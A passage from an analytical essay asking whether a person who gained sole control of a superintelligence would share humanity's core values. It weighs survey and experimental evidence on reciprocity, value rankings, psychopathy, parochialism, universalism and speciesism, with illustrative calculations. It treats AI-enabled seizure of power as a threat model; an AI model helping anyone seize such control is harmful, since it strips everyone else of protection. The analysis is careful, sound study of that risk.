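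Revenge explains at least part of this. The players who contribute most are also the most likely to have punished free riders in an earlier round, so a free rider who has lost money can retaliate against them without knowing exactly who punished him. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation (disapproval of things like tax evasion and fare dodging). This is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it can't establish that the rule of law makes people less vengeful. But the experiments show that people seeking revenge can harm those who sustain cooperation in a group. A controller with the same urge might retaliate against the journalists, officials and colleagues who once tried to hold him to the rules.

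Reciprocity also depends on what people count as an injury. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett and colleagues, 2016) compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. Participants heard stories about acts such as theft and poisoning, committed either on purpose or by accident. People in all ten societies gave some weight to intentions, but how much varied greatly between societies and also depended on the kind of offence.

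### Reciprocity without mutual dependence

The deeper trouble with reciprocity is that it depends on the other party's power to help or harm. Suppose that treating someone decently costs the controller c. In return, that person will with probability p provide help worth b and refrain from harm worth h. As a bargain, decency pays when

p × (b + h) > c.

Past rulers needed their subjects and had reason to fear them, so b and h were large. For a controller with a superintelligence, both are close to zero, and so is the left side of the inequality. Abundance would make c very small too, but even a small c isn't worth bearing if the controller gets nothing in return.

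People evidently repay good and bad treatment even when they gain nothing by it. In the ultimatum game, responders refuse low offers even though they lose money and will never meet the proposer again. A controller could likewise go on reciprocating after he had stopped needing anyone. But gratitude depends on what someone has done. It might protect his old friends, the engineers who built the system and the nurse who once looked after his mother, but billions of people will have done nothing for him, and those born later could do very little. The same disposition would also lead him to retaliate against his enemies.

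A controller might also want things that only people can give him, such as love, company or admiration. This is a better reason for hope, since b would then be more than zero for at least some people. But frightened people can fake admiration convincingly, and a few hundred people could probably supply all the company he wanted, so these wants would do little for anyone else.

The comparison between small-scale societies comes closest to testing whether generosity depends on interdependence. Henrich and colleagues found that people made more generous offers in societies where cooperation brought greater benefits and where markets were a larger part of life. Together, these two factors explained a substantial portion of the differences between groups. Lamalera's whale hunters, who need one another to fill a boat, offered more than half. The Machiguenga and Quichua, whose families largely support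 themselves, offered about a quarter. Some groups fit the pattern less well. The Hadza offered less than their rank would suggest, and the Orma offered more, perhaps because they trade a great deal. The evidence is also limited because the study covered so few societies and the researchers constructed the rankings themselves.

If depending on others makes people generous, a person who no longer depends on anyone has lost what made him generous. But the players in these games were anonymous and met only once, so the whale hunters gave generously to people who could never repay them. They seem to have brought their everyday habits into the game, which gives some support to the idea that a controller might stay fair out of habit. However, the hunters went back to relying on each other at sea after the game, whereas a controller would not return to a life of depending on others.

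So the argument from shared values depends on care and fairness. Neither is defined in terms of what the other party can do in return. A standard of equal shares gives a beggar as much as a general, and need tends to grow as people lose power, so a controller who cared would have more reason to help his subjects the more helpless they became. The games give much better evidence about fairness than about care, because the experimenters never told players that their partner was hungry or ill.

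## From a shared ranking of values to any one individual

Psychologists who study values ask people directly how much care matters to them. Many use an approach developed by Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who defines values as desirable goals that guide people across situations and vary in importance. He derived ten values from three requirements of human life: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping the group alive.

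Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Benevolence and universalism, which both involve looking beyond one's own interests, are opposite achievement and power, and people who give more weight to one pair usually give less to the other. Surveys based on the theory can therefore show whether people put care above power, as well as whether they hold both values.

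### What people put first

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared value rankings from 63 nations. Respondents rated more than 50 specific values, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations and checked the results against samples of schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54.

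| Value | Main concern | Rank, 13 national samples | Rank, teachers | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people | 2–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Restraint and obedience to norms | 5 | 5 | 6 |
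| Achievement | Success by social standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status, wealth and control over people | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi measured agreement by correlating the ten averages in each national sample with the averages across the other samples. The mean correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean that the patterns matched perfectly, and the lowest was 0.80, for Chile. Some samples were narrow (the Chinese one consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai), but the teachers and students produced much the same ranking in many more countries.

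In the black African samples, teachers and students on average put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The data from a few of these samples were unreliable, perhaps because rating abstract words on a numerical scale is an odd task, but Schwartz and Bardi think this difference from the shared ranking is real.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three larger datasets that each measured values differently, including one that covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Values associated with autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with other people) were important everywhere, and people agreed closely about them. Only conformity values varied as expected if culture determined them.

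These results support the argument from shared values more strongly than the ethnographies did, because the ethnographies couldn't show how societies rank their values. If most people in most countries cared more about power than kindness, and were willing to admit it, these surveys would have shown it.

### What the averages hide

Benevolence, the value at the top of the ranking, covers helpfulness, honesty, forgiveness, loyalty and responsibility towards the people one deals with most, such as family and friends. Concern for everyone else belongs to universalism. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence comes first because families and other close groups can't function without it, while universalism matters mainly when people must deal with those they don't readily identify with. Almost everyone a controller ruled would be a stranger to him, so even if he put benevolence first, it would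 give him little reason to help them.

The ranking is also based on averages, which a small minority can hardly affect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second-ranked value in some country averages 4.5, and that everyone there rates benevolence at 5 except a fraction q who rate it at 0. Benevolence then averages 5 × (1 − q), which is above 4.5 as long as q is below 10 percent. Nearly a tenth of the population could care nothing about the people around them, and benevolence would still rank first.

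Although power ranks last on average, it can still matter to many people, since respondents tend to rate most values as at least somewhat important. Some people also value power far more than average, and they are more likely than others to seek it, so its low average rank is not very reassuring.

Respondents may also be paying lip service to kindness. Schwartz and Bardi answer this concern with two findings. Values measured in this way correlate with behaviour, including voting, cooperation and delinquency, in studies from many countries. And in Finland and Israel, people more inclined to present themselves in a good light did not report different values from anyone else.

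These answers work well for the average respondent. But a correlation with behaviour shows only that people who rate benevolence highly tend to act more kindly than people who don't, not how kind either group is. Nearly all of that behaviour also took place where other people could reward or punish it. And evidence that most Finns answer honestly is little help in judging the few people who care for nobody, who may also be the most willing to lie about it.

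### Differences between countries and between neighbours

Researchers can measure how much people disagree by splitting the variance, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. One part lies between countries and comes from differences in national averages. The rest lies within countries and comes from differences between compatriots. The share that lies between countries is

between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance).

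The share of variance that lies between countries is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if everyone in a country gives the same answer but countries differ. It is usually small for personal values. Differences between language groups, for example, account for about 7 to 17 percent of the variance. The share is larger for attitudes to religion and sexuality, roughly a quarter to a third, but most of the variation is still between people who live in the same country.

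This is also true of two of the values in the common core. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) measured altruism and reciprocity, including revenge, in a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90 percent of the world's population. These traits differed substantially between countries and even more among people in the same country.

Researchers disagree about whether values differ more within countries than between them. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued in 2010 that differences between nations "dwarf" those within them. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, reply that this doesn't hold for Schwartz's values in Europe, where national averages are close together compared with the spread among individuals. The two sides may disagree partly because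 they measured different things. Inglehart and Welzel's map of cultures gives religion a prominent place, and countries differ considerably on religion.

Magun and colleagues used a statistical method to group 61,299 Europeans by their whole pattern of answers. They found six groups, all of which were present in each of the 33 countries. A later version, *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2016), found five groups in 29 countries, so the exact number probably shouldn't be given much weight. Both versions suggest that countries differ mainly in how many people belong to each group. Neither version could count people who lack care altogether, because the method would probably merge such a small group into a larger one.

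Even if cultures differ little, people could still disagree a lot, because a small share of variance between countries only means that most of the variance is between individuals within them. Suppose that 10 percent of the variance in care lies between countries. On a convenient scale, national averages might then have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 1, and individuals within a country a standard deviation of 3, since 1² ÷ (1² + 3²) = 0.1. Suppose also that care follows a bell curve in each country, and that a person lacks the core if their care falls more than 7 points below the world average.

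About 1 percent of people fall below that line in a country with an average level of care, compared with about 0.4 percent where the average is one point higher and about 2.3 percent where it is one point lower. The kinder country is clearly better, but if it had 50 million people, roughly 190,000 of them would still lack the core. If the differences between countries vanished, about 1 percent of people in every country would still fall below the line.

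### How many people lack the core

Psychopathy is the closest thing to a clinical category for people who lack the core shared values. Its usual signs include shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and an inability to love, often hidden by charm. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who shaped the modern concept in the 1940s, thought that these traits mattered more than criminal behaviour and that some psychopaths never commit a crime.

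Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies with a total of 11,497 participants, all from North America, Europe or Australia. They estimated the overall prevalence at 4.5 percent, but rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent. The estimate depended heavily on how researchers measured psychopathy and whom they tested.

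| Group or measure | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Hare's checklist (any version) | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Workers in organizations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The checklist, by the psychologist Robert Hare, is the standard instrument for assessing psychopathy in prisons. An assessor interviews the person, reads his files and scores 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. A score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Some of the items concern juvenile delinquency and broken parole, so the checklist could miss a callous person who has never been in trouble with the law. Such a person may be better placed to gain control of a superintelligence than someone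 with a long criminal record.

Most of the other instruments are self-report questionnaires, and their cut-offs can be quite arbitrary. Four of the 15 studies used a scale on which the average person scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 70 picks out about 2 percent of the reference population and a cut-off of 65 about 7 percent, however kind or callous that population is. These cut-offs therefore identify people who are unusually callous for their society.

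Much of the evidence also suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, with no natural line between psychopaths and everyone else. The share of people who lack the core then depends on how little someone must care about others to count as lacking it. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites warnings that the prevalence of psychopathy may reach 6, 12 or 21 percent in some studies and groups. Those numbers are hard to take at face value. About 1 percent seems more reasonable for severe cases, though the confidence interval for that estimate includes zero.

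Sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, is a different trait from psychopathy and more dangerous in a controller of superintelligence, because a sadist wants his subjects to suffer, while a psychopath may just not care whether they do. Sanz-García and colleagues did not estimate how common sadism is, and their figures for psychopathy can't be used as an estimate of it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a forum essay on bad human values, lists sadism and psychopathy as malevolent traits, along with narcissism, spite and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). It also warns about fanatics, who may have normal empathy and still think cruelty is right.

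### Who ends up in control

People with some of these traits may be more likely to win a struggle for power. Davidson expects anyone who seizes power for himself and a small group to be rather self-obsessed, with elevated "dark triad" traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism).

Evidence from workplaces weakly supports the same conclusion. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey of 5,400 people in which chief executives were among the ten British occupational groups with the most psychopathic traits. Priests, chefs and civil servants were also in the top ten, which suggests that the list reflects something besides power. A separate survey of 3,388 people found higher levels of such traits in managers than in people in other positions. Both results concern average levels of a trait, so they don't show how many leaders lack care altogether.

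The 12.9 percent figure for organizations comes from only three samples, totaling 668 people. One sample was American managers and executives, another was Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and the third was the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom were low-level employees. Compared with the community figure of 1.9 percent, the organizational figure would imply that psychopaths are between seven and eight times as likely as other people to work in such places. Differences in measurement probably explain part of that gap, since both Australian studies used questionnaires with the statistical cut-offs described above.

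So nobody knows how strongly the struggle for control would favour people without the core, but it is easy to calculate what would follow from a given advantage. Let q be the share of people who lack the core, and suppose that they are r times as likely as others to gain control. Their share among controllers is then

r × q ÷ (r × q + 1 − q).

If 1 percent of people lack the core and are 10 times as likely as others to gain control, they make up 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9 percent of controllers. If they are 30 times as likely, they make up about 23 percent. The table gives more cases. All the multipliers are illustrative, and so is the first row, which might represent a rarer trait such as severe sadism.

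| Share of the population | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely | 30 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 4.5% | 12% | 32% | 59% |

Small advantages can compound into a multiplier of 10. Suppose that a person has to win six contests to reach the top, such as promotions, elections and boardroom fights, and that people without the core are one and a half times as likely as others to win each one. Their overall advantage is 1.5⁶, or about 11. But colleagues learn whom not to trust, and if people without the core do worse than others in the later contests, the overall multiplier could fall below 1.

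How someone gains control therefore matters a great deal. A coup selects for people willing to betray and kill, while a founder whose company builds the first superintelligence may have needed mostly talent and luck. Davidson adds that whether someone seizes power depends less on his long-term goals than on his respect for law, property and other people's freedom. Someone who cares deeply about the world might seize control because he thinks he could improve it. If many people did so, seizures of power would select less strongly against people who care about the world, though they would still select against people who show restraint.

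### When ruthlessness no longer pays

Davidson also gives a reason to worry less about ruthless rulers. People with dark traits often harm others to get things such as money or safety from rivals. Someone who already rules the world and has very advanced technology has less reason to mistreat anyone, so he might behave better once his position is secure.

This is persuasive about some selfish people. A man who cheats his business partners for money has no need to cheat them when he can have anything money buys. *Two sources of human misalignment* adds that altruists could offer some of their resources to purely selfish people, who might in return accept slightly less efficient technology that causes much less suffering. That would work only if the altruists still had resources, and a sole controller might have left them none.

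A controller with no reason to harm his subjects may still have no reason to help them. If he is indifferent to them, he might let them starve because feeding them never occurred to him or because he wanted their farmland for something else. And until he became secure, he would have all the usual motives for violence, along with an increasingly powerful AI to carry it out.

Abundance doesn't satisfy every selfish desire either. Schwartz's power value includes wealth, which a superintelligence could supply without limit, but it also includes status and control over people. A ruler who enjoys being obeyed needs people to obey him, and if he also enjoys being feared, he has to give them a reason to fear him. Davidson makes an exception for sadism and revenge, where harm is the goal. Better technology gives a sadist more ways to hurt people without removing his reasons for doing so.

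The reply could still improve the odds considerably. In the case where 9 percent of controllers lack the core, if nine in ten of those would stop harming people once they were secure, fewer than 1 percent of all controllers would remain dangerous. On the earlier scale, with extinction at 0 and a decent future at 1, the dangerous 9 percent would cancel out the benefits of all the others if their futures were worth about −10. With fewer than 1 percent, those futures would have to be worth around −100. The average outcome would therefore be much better, but the remaining dangerous controllers would be the ones who want to do harm, and the reply gives no reason to expect a limit on how much they would do.

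## Whether care and fairness reach outsiders

A controller could hold all the values in the common core and still apply them to only a few people. The scope premise is that his care and fairness cover everyone at his mercy. The obvious objection is that the care people share everywhere is for their own people. Much of the evidence for shared values fits this objection well. The rules in the ethnographies include helping kin and fighting for one's group, and benevolence, the value most people rank first, concerns family and friends.

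How much this matters depends on the controller's attitude to outsiders. Suppose he gives full weight to what happens to an insider and a weight of w to the same thing happening to an outsider. If he has equal concern for both, w is 1. If he has lesser concern for outsiders, w is between 0 and 1. If he is hostile, w is negative, and he counts their losses as gains. He will do something that brings insiders a benefit B and outsiders a harm H whenever

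B > w × H.

A hostile controller will harm outsiders even if insiders gain nothing, so hostility removes the floor on how outsiders are treated. A controller with lesser concern won't harm them for nothing, and he will help them when insiders lose nothing by it. But when interests conflict and w is 0.1, a harm of 100 to outsiders counts as only 10, so a gain of 11 for insiders justifies it. The scope premise therefore requires w to be large enough to protect outsiders in the conflicts that actually arise, though it doesn't require equal concern.

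### Compatriots and foreigners

Parochialism is treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. Romano, Sutter and colleagues measured it in an online experiment with 18,411 people, reported in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021). The 42 nations hold about 73 percent of the world's population.

Participants played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, which, like the public-goods games, sets individual gain against joint gain. Each player had 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average wage in the player's country, and could give any number of them to a partner. The partner received twice the amount given and could give in the same way. Each player made 12 decisions, each with a new partner, and never learned what the partners did. Some partners were compatriots, some were foreigners whose country the player knew, and some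 had no stated nationality.

Players gave away about 41 percent of their units on average, and they gave more to compatriots than to the other partners. The gap was fairly small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If gifts followed a bell curve, a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than a random gift to someone else about 56 percent of the time. But the gap appeared in all 42 nations, ranging from 0.05 standard deviations in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, and was statistically significant in 39 of them.

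Culture explained very little of the variation in parochialism. Gaps were about as similar between nations with very different cultures as between nations with related ones, and neither the rule of law nor religiosity predicted their size. Individuals differed much more, with a standard deviation of 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so only about 1 percent of the variance was between nations. Some of the variation within nations is presumably noise, since each person made only 12 choices, but we could still infer almost nothing from a controller's nationality about how parochial he is.

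For half of the decisions, players knew that their choices would appear on a website under a nickname. They gave slightly more in public, whoever the partner was, but they favoured compatriots about equally in public and in private. This counts against the idea that people favour their own group mainly to look good to its members. A controller would therefore probably still favour his own group when nobody was watching. But players also gave to foreigners in private, so their generosity didn't depend entirely on being seen. Neither inference is very strong, because having choices posted under a nickname puts little social pressure on players.

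Most of the players were also deciding about imaginary money. Romano and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland real money and found no difference in cooperation or favouritism between them and unpaid participants.

The companion paper *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations* (2021), by Romano, Sutter and colleagues, tested whether political views predict parochialism by asking the same participants to place themselves on a scale from conservative to liberal. Conservatives favoured compatriots slightly more, but the correlation was only about 0.02 and was significant in just six nations. Ideology accounted for less than a tenth of 1 percent of the variance. The link was stronger in rich and well-governed countries. Liberals identified more with the world as a whole, with a correlation of 0.11, so political views predicted people's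 stated loyalties better than how they used their units.

### Choosing between an insider and a stranger

Each decision in that experiment involved only one partner, so nobody had to choose between a compatriot and a foreigner. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) report a survey in which nearly 64,000 people in 60 countries did face such a choice. Respondents were asked to imagine that they had $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. In two of the questions, one recipient was an insider, such as a relative, friend, neighbour or fellow believer, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In another, the recipients were a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

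The more distant person received about 37 percent of the money on average. About 27 percent of respondents split it equally overall, 60 percent gave more to the insider but not everything, and 6 percent always gave the insider everything. People favoured their families most in 55 of the 60 countries.

These splits imply values of w under a standard model, used by Cappelen and colleagues, in which each extra dollar matters less to someone the more he already has (logarithmic utility). In this model, a person who gives a share s to the stranger values the stranger's welfare at s ÷ (1 − s) times the insider's. The last column of the table shows, using the inequality above, how much harm to a stranger such a person would accept for each unit of benefit to an insider.

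| Share given to the stranger | Where this was about the average | Implied w | Harm accepted per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | China, India, Israel | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 37% | All respondents | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 46% | Ethiopia | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 50% | Equal split | 1 | 1 |

The weights are rough, and they probably overstate how readily people would harm anyone, because declining to give someone money is much easier than hurting them. They are also relative, so a person who cares about nobody could still split the money equally, since none of it is theirs to keep. The survey therefore can't show whether an impartial controller would be kind. Still, most people seem to give strangers a weight well above zero, which is more encouraging than the objection would suggest.

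Country explained only 8.4 percent of the variance. Older people, men and religious people gave strangers somewhat less, and richer people also gave less, but by a smaller margin. An 80-year-old gave about 5 percentage points less than a 20-year-old, and men gave about 2 points less than women. Graduates and city dwellers were more universalist in rich Western countries but not in poorer ones. A controller is quite likely to be a rich man past his youth, so these differences suggest he would give strangers less than the average person would, but they are too small to matter much.

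Comparing countries, Cappelen and colleagues found less universalism where extended families were historically close-knit and where farming depended on irrigation, which requires neighbours to work together. Universalism was higher in countries with more Christians or more democracy. It was, if anything, slightly lower in richer countries, which fits poorly with the view that prosperity by itself widens people's sympathies.

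The researchers also asked some respondents to do what they considered morally right. These respondents gave the insider only 0.6 percentage points less than the 63.4 percent that others gave. So most people who favour insiders believe they owe more to their own group, rather than privately accepting an impartial standard and failing to live up to it. A controller who believed the same would feel no guilt about favouring insiders.

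### Preference for insiders and ill will towards outsiders

People who give more to insiders than to outsiders may do so because they like insiders or because they dislike outsiders. Researchers can separate the two by adding a partner whose group is unknown. If people treat insiders better than this partner, they favour insiders, and if they treat outsiders worse than this partner, they penalize outsiders.

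Most of the evidence suggests that people favour insiders. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined 212 experiments and found that people treated insiders better than outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. They attribute the gap to a preference for insiders, and both of the 42-nation papers reached the same conclusion. Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch (2022), in *Are strangers just enemies you have not yet met?*, compared neutral and hostile relations between groups in Ethiopia and concluded that people's bias depended on how homogeneous their own group was, not on enmity between groups.

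*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* reports an exception, in which people cooperated less with outsiders than with unclassified strangers. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly, so either mistrust or ill will could explain the result.

A more serious limitation is that players in most of these games can only help or decline to help. The experiment by Romano and colleagues therefore can't distinguish someone willing to destroy a foreigner's money from someone who only kept his own. They concede that a prisoner's dilemma may be a poor setting for studying the wish to harm outsiders, and suggest games in which players can impose costs on outsiders.

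Balliet and colleagues also found that players favoured their own group less when they did not depend on each other. The gap between how they treated insiders and outsiders was 0.42 standard deviations in social dilemmas, where each player's result depends on the other's choice, and 0.19 in situations such as the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other just receives it. A controller of superintelligence is in the dictator's position, so he might favour his own group less than ordinary people do. But that wouldn't necessarily mean he treats outsiders better, because the gap also shrinks when a person treats insiders worse.

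### Altruism that evolved with war

Even if hostility is rare in the laboratory, it could have the same origins as kindness within groups. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, built a computer simulation to test this. They use "parochial" to mean hostile towards other groups, which is a stronger sense than the other researchers give it. In their model, an altruist's actions benefit members of his group but leave him worse off.

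Each simulated person is either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, shared among all 26 members of their generation in the group. Each altruist gets back less than 0.001, so selection within the group works against altruists. Selection also works against parochial people, because tolerant people gain from peaceful exchange with other groups.

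Every generation, each group meets another. The chance that the meeting is hostile is 1 minus the proportion of tolerant people in one group times the proportion in the other, so if half of each group is tolerant, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent. A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war when one group has a larger proportion of parochial altruists, the only people willing to fight. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, it also kills some of the other group's survivors and replaces them with its own offspring.

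Over many generations, the population spent most of the time near one of two states. In one, about 85 percent of people were altruistic, about 85 percent were parochial, and three quarters of meetings were hostile. In the other, both shares were about 15 percent and hostility was much rarer. Neither altruism nor hostility could spread on its own, but they could spread together because groups with many parochial altruists won wars. The warlike state required deaths of only 3.6 percent of the population per generation, less than a third of an estimate based on archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

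If human altruism evolved in this way, a controller's devotion to his own people is no evidence that he will be gentle with others, and could be a warning sign. But the simulation shows only that this history is possible. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and they deliberately left out another way altruism might spread, through emigration from successful groups. The laboratory findings also fit the model only partly, because they show plenty of favouritism towards insiders but little of the hostility to outsiders that should accompany it.

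### A controller devoted to his nation

Imagine a controller who sincerely loves his country. He is honest and generous with his compatriots, divides wealth fairly among them and takes no pleasure in anyone's pain. He would do well on most of the tests of shared values described so far. But he sees the rest of the world as an obstacle to his country, because foreigners occupy land his people once held and their descendants might one day build a rival superintelligence.

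Outsiders get some protection from being so numerous. Suppose the controller's country has 100 million people and the other 7.9 billion live elsewhere. A plan that harmed each foreigner as much as it benefited each compatriot would fail his own test unless w, the weight he gives a foreigner's welfare relative to a compatriot's, was below 0.1 ÷ 7.9, or about 0.013. Nearly everyone in the survey who gave strangers anything probably had a larger w.

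This protection works only if he adds up individual people, and a patriot may think in terms of his nation and its rivals instead. It also does little for small groups. Suppose a million foreigners live on land he wants for his 100 million compatriots. With w at 0.6, he would expel them if each lost less than about 167 times what each compatriot gained. An impartial controller who added up gains and losses this way would also expel them if that ratio were below 100, so equal concern wouldn't be enough to protect them unless he also had some respect for their rights.

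Abundance could make such conflicts rarer, but two nations can't both have exclusive possession of the same holy city or both be supreme. Even without hating anyone, a controller who wanted his country to be safe forever might decide that other peoples had to be powerless forever, and perhaps that there should be fewer of them. The common core of values would constrain him only if it covered foreigners. The scope premise therefore can't be guaranteed to hold for every controller, however much people care about outsiders on average.

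### Whether group boundaries can widen

Defenders of the argument can reply that group boundaries are flexible. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Cappelen and colleagues quote, wrote in 1981 that the circle of altruism had broadened from family and tribe to nation and race, and was beginning to include all human beings. Including animals and digital minds would be a further step. Most members of a nation are strangers to each other, so people who make sacrifices for their compatriots are already loyal to far more people than they know. Choi and Bowles agree that teaching and other social experience can readily redirect or even override parochialism.

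The best evidence that institutions can widen concern comes from research on democracy. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups within the same country, some of which had spent more of their lives under democratic rule. A lifetime at the top of a ten-point democracy scale was associated with giving strangers 3 to 4 percentage points more than a lifetime at the bottom. Migrants from more democratic countries were also more universalist than other migrants in the same place.

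However, this evidence mostly concerns strangers in people's own country. For foreigners, the estimate from age groups was smaller and, after controls for demographics, could easily have been due to chance. Among migrants, it was close to zero. The researchers also believed that interviewers or respondents had reversed the answers of about 7 percent of respondents, and the result for age groups depends on how they handled those answers. With the original answers, the link with democracy was no longer statistically significant.

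Whether people extend care and fairness to outsiders may also depend on their needing each other. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that people probably identify with a group because they cooperate in it, and not the other way round. In *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017), Romano, Balliet and colleagues found that concern for reputation made people cooperate more with both insiders and outsiders, which they think may offset favouritism. Someone who controlled a superintelligence would hardly feel pressure to cooperate with others or to protect their reputation.

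The boundaries of people's concern are flexible, so they can also narrow. A man who thinks of himself as a citizen of the world while his company depends on foreign engineers and customers might think of himself mainly as a father once he needs neither. The survey suggests that most people already favour their family most, and concern limited to even a large family would exclude nearly everyone.

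## Whether shared values protect animals and digital minds

A controller would have power over animals and perhaps digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, such as AI systems or simulated brains. Nobody knows whether digital minds could be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. If they could, a controller who cared about every human being might still allow an enormous amount of suffering.

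A defender of the argument from shared values can reply that it was only about people. That is consistent, but it weakens the conclusion, since human control would then be safe for humans but might be terrible for all other beings. A stronger conclusion requires the scope premise to hold for beings who aren't human.

### How far people's concern extends

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests they think matter morally. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) treats this concern as a matter of degree. On the paper's Moral Expansiveness Scale, people place each of 30 entities in one of four zones. The inner circle, worth 3 points, is for entities whose welfare a person feels obliged to ensure. The outer circle is worth 2 points, the fringes 1, and everything outside the boundary 0, so totals run from 0 to 90.

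The entities come from ten categories, none of which is for machines. Six are human: family and friends, the person's own group, outsiders, revered people, stigmatized people and villains. The other four are animals with high sentience, animals with low sentience, plants and the environment.

In a sample of 117 Americans, the average total was 44. Family and friends ranked first, followed by all the other human categories except villains, then the more sentient animals, the environment, the less sentient animals, and plants. Villains ranked last, so a controller with these priorities would give the least weight to people they regarded as villains.

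A person's total score doesn't show which entities they leave out. Eighteen of the 30 entities are human, so someone who gave the fullest concern to every human and none to anything else would score 54. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) reports a much lower average, 46, among 6,665 people in 36 countries, most of them young and all recruited through universities. Only about 4 percent of the variance was between countries, so a controller's nationality would tell us little about the size of his moral circle. But the paper analyses only totals, so we can't say whether countries agree as closely about animals.

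### Valuing lives by species

Psychologists use "speciesism" to mean giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, notes that ethicists disagree about whether it is a prejudice like racism, but researchers can measure it without settling that question.

*The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) introduces a scale of speciesism. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with six statements, such as that humans have the right to use animals however they want. The average among 1,108 Americans was 3.64, so the typical participant disagreed slightly with the speciesist position. Scores were stable over four weeks, and people with higher scores also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. Participants valued some species less than others even after the researchers accounted for beliefs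 about intelligence and sentience.

People look much more speciesist when they have to choose whom to save. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults which of two sinking boats to save. The table shows their answers when each boat had one passenger.

| Choice | Group | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
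|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Human or dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Human or pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Human or pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

Choosing between one person and 100 dogs, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs and 61 percent of the adults saved the person. An adult who adds up lives and still saves the person gives a dog less than a hundredth of a human's weight. The average person in the 60-country survey of universalism gave a stranger about 0.59 of an insider's weight. The comparison is loose, because splitting money is very different from rescuing the drowning, and some adults may refuse to add up animal lives. But the gap is so wide that most people probably care far less about animals, even popular ones, than about human strangers.

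The children's preference for humans did not grow reliably stronger between the ages of 5 and 9, so Wilks and colleagues suspect that people learn the strong adult preference in adolescence, as they discover how their society uses animals. The children were mostly white and from cities, and children raised around livestock might answer differently.

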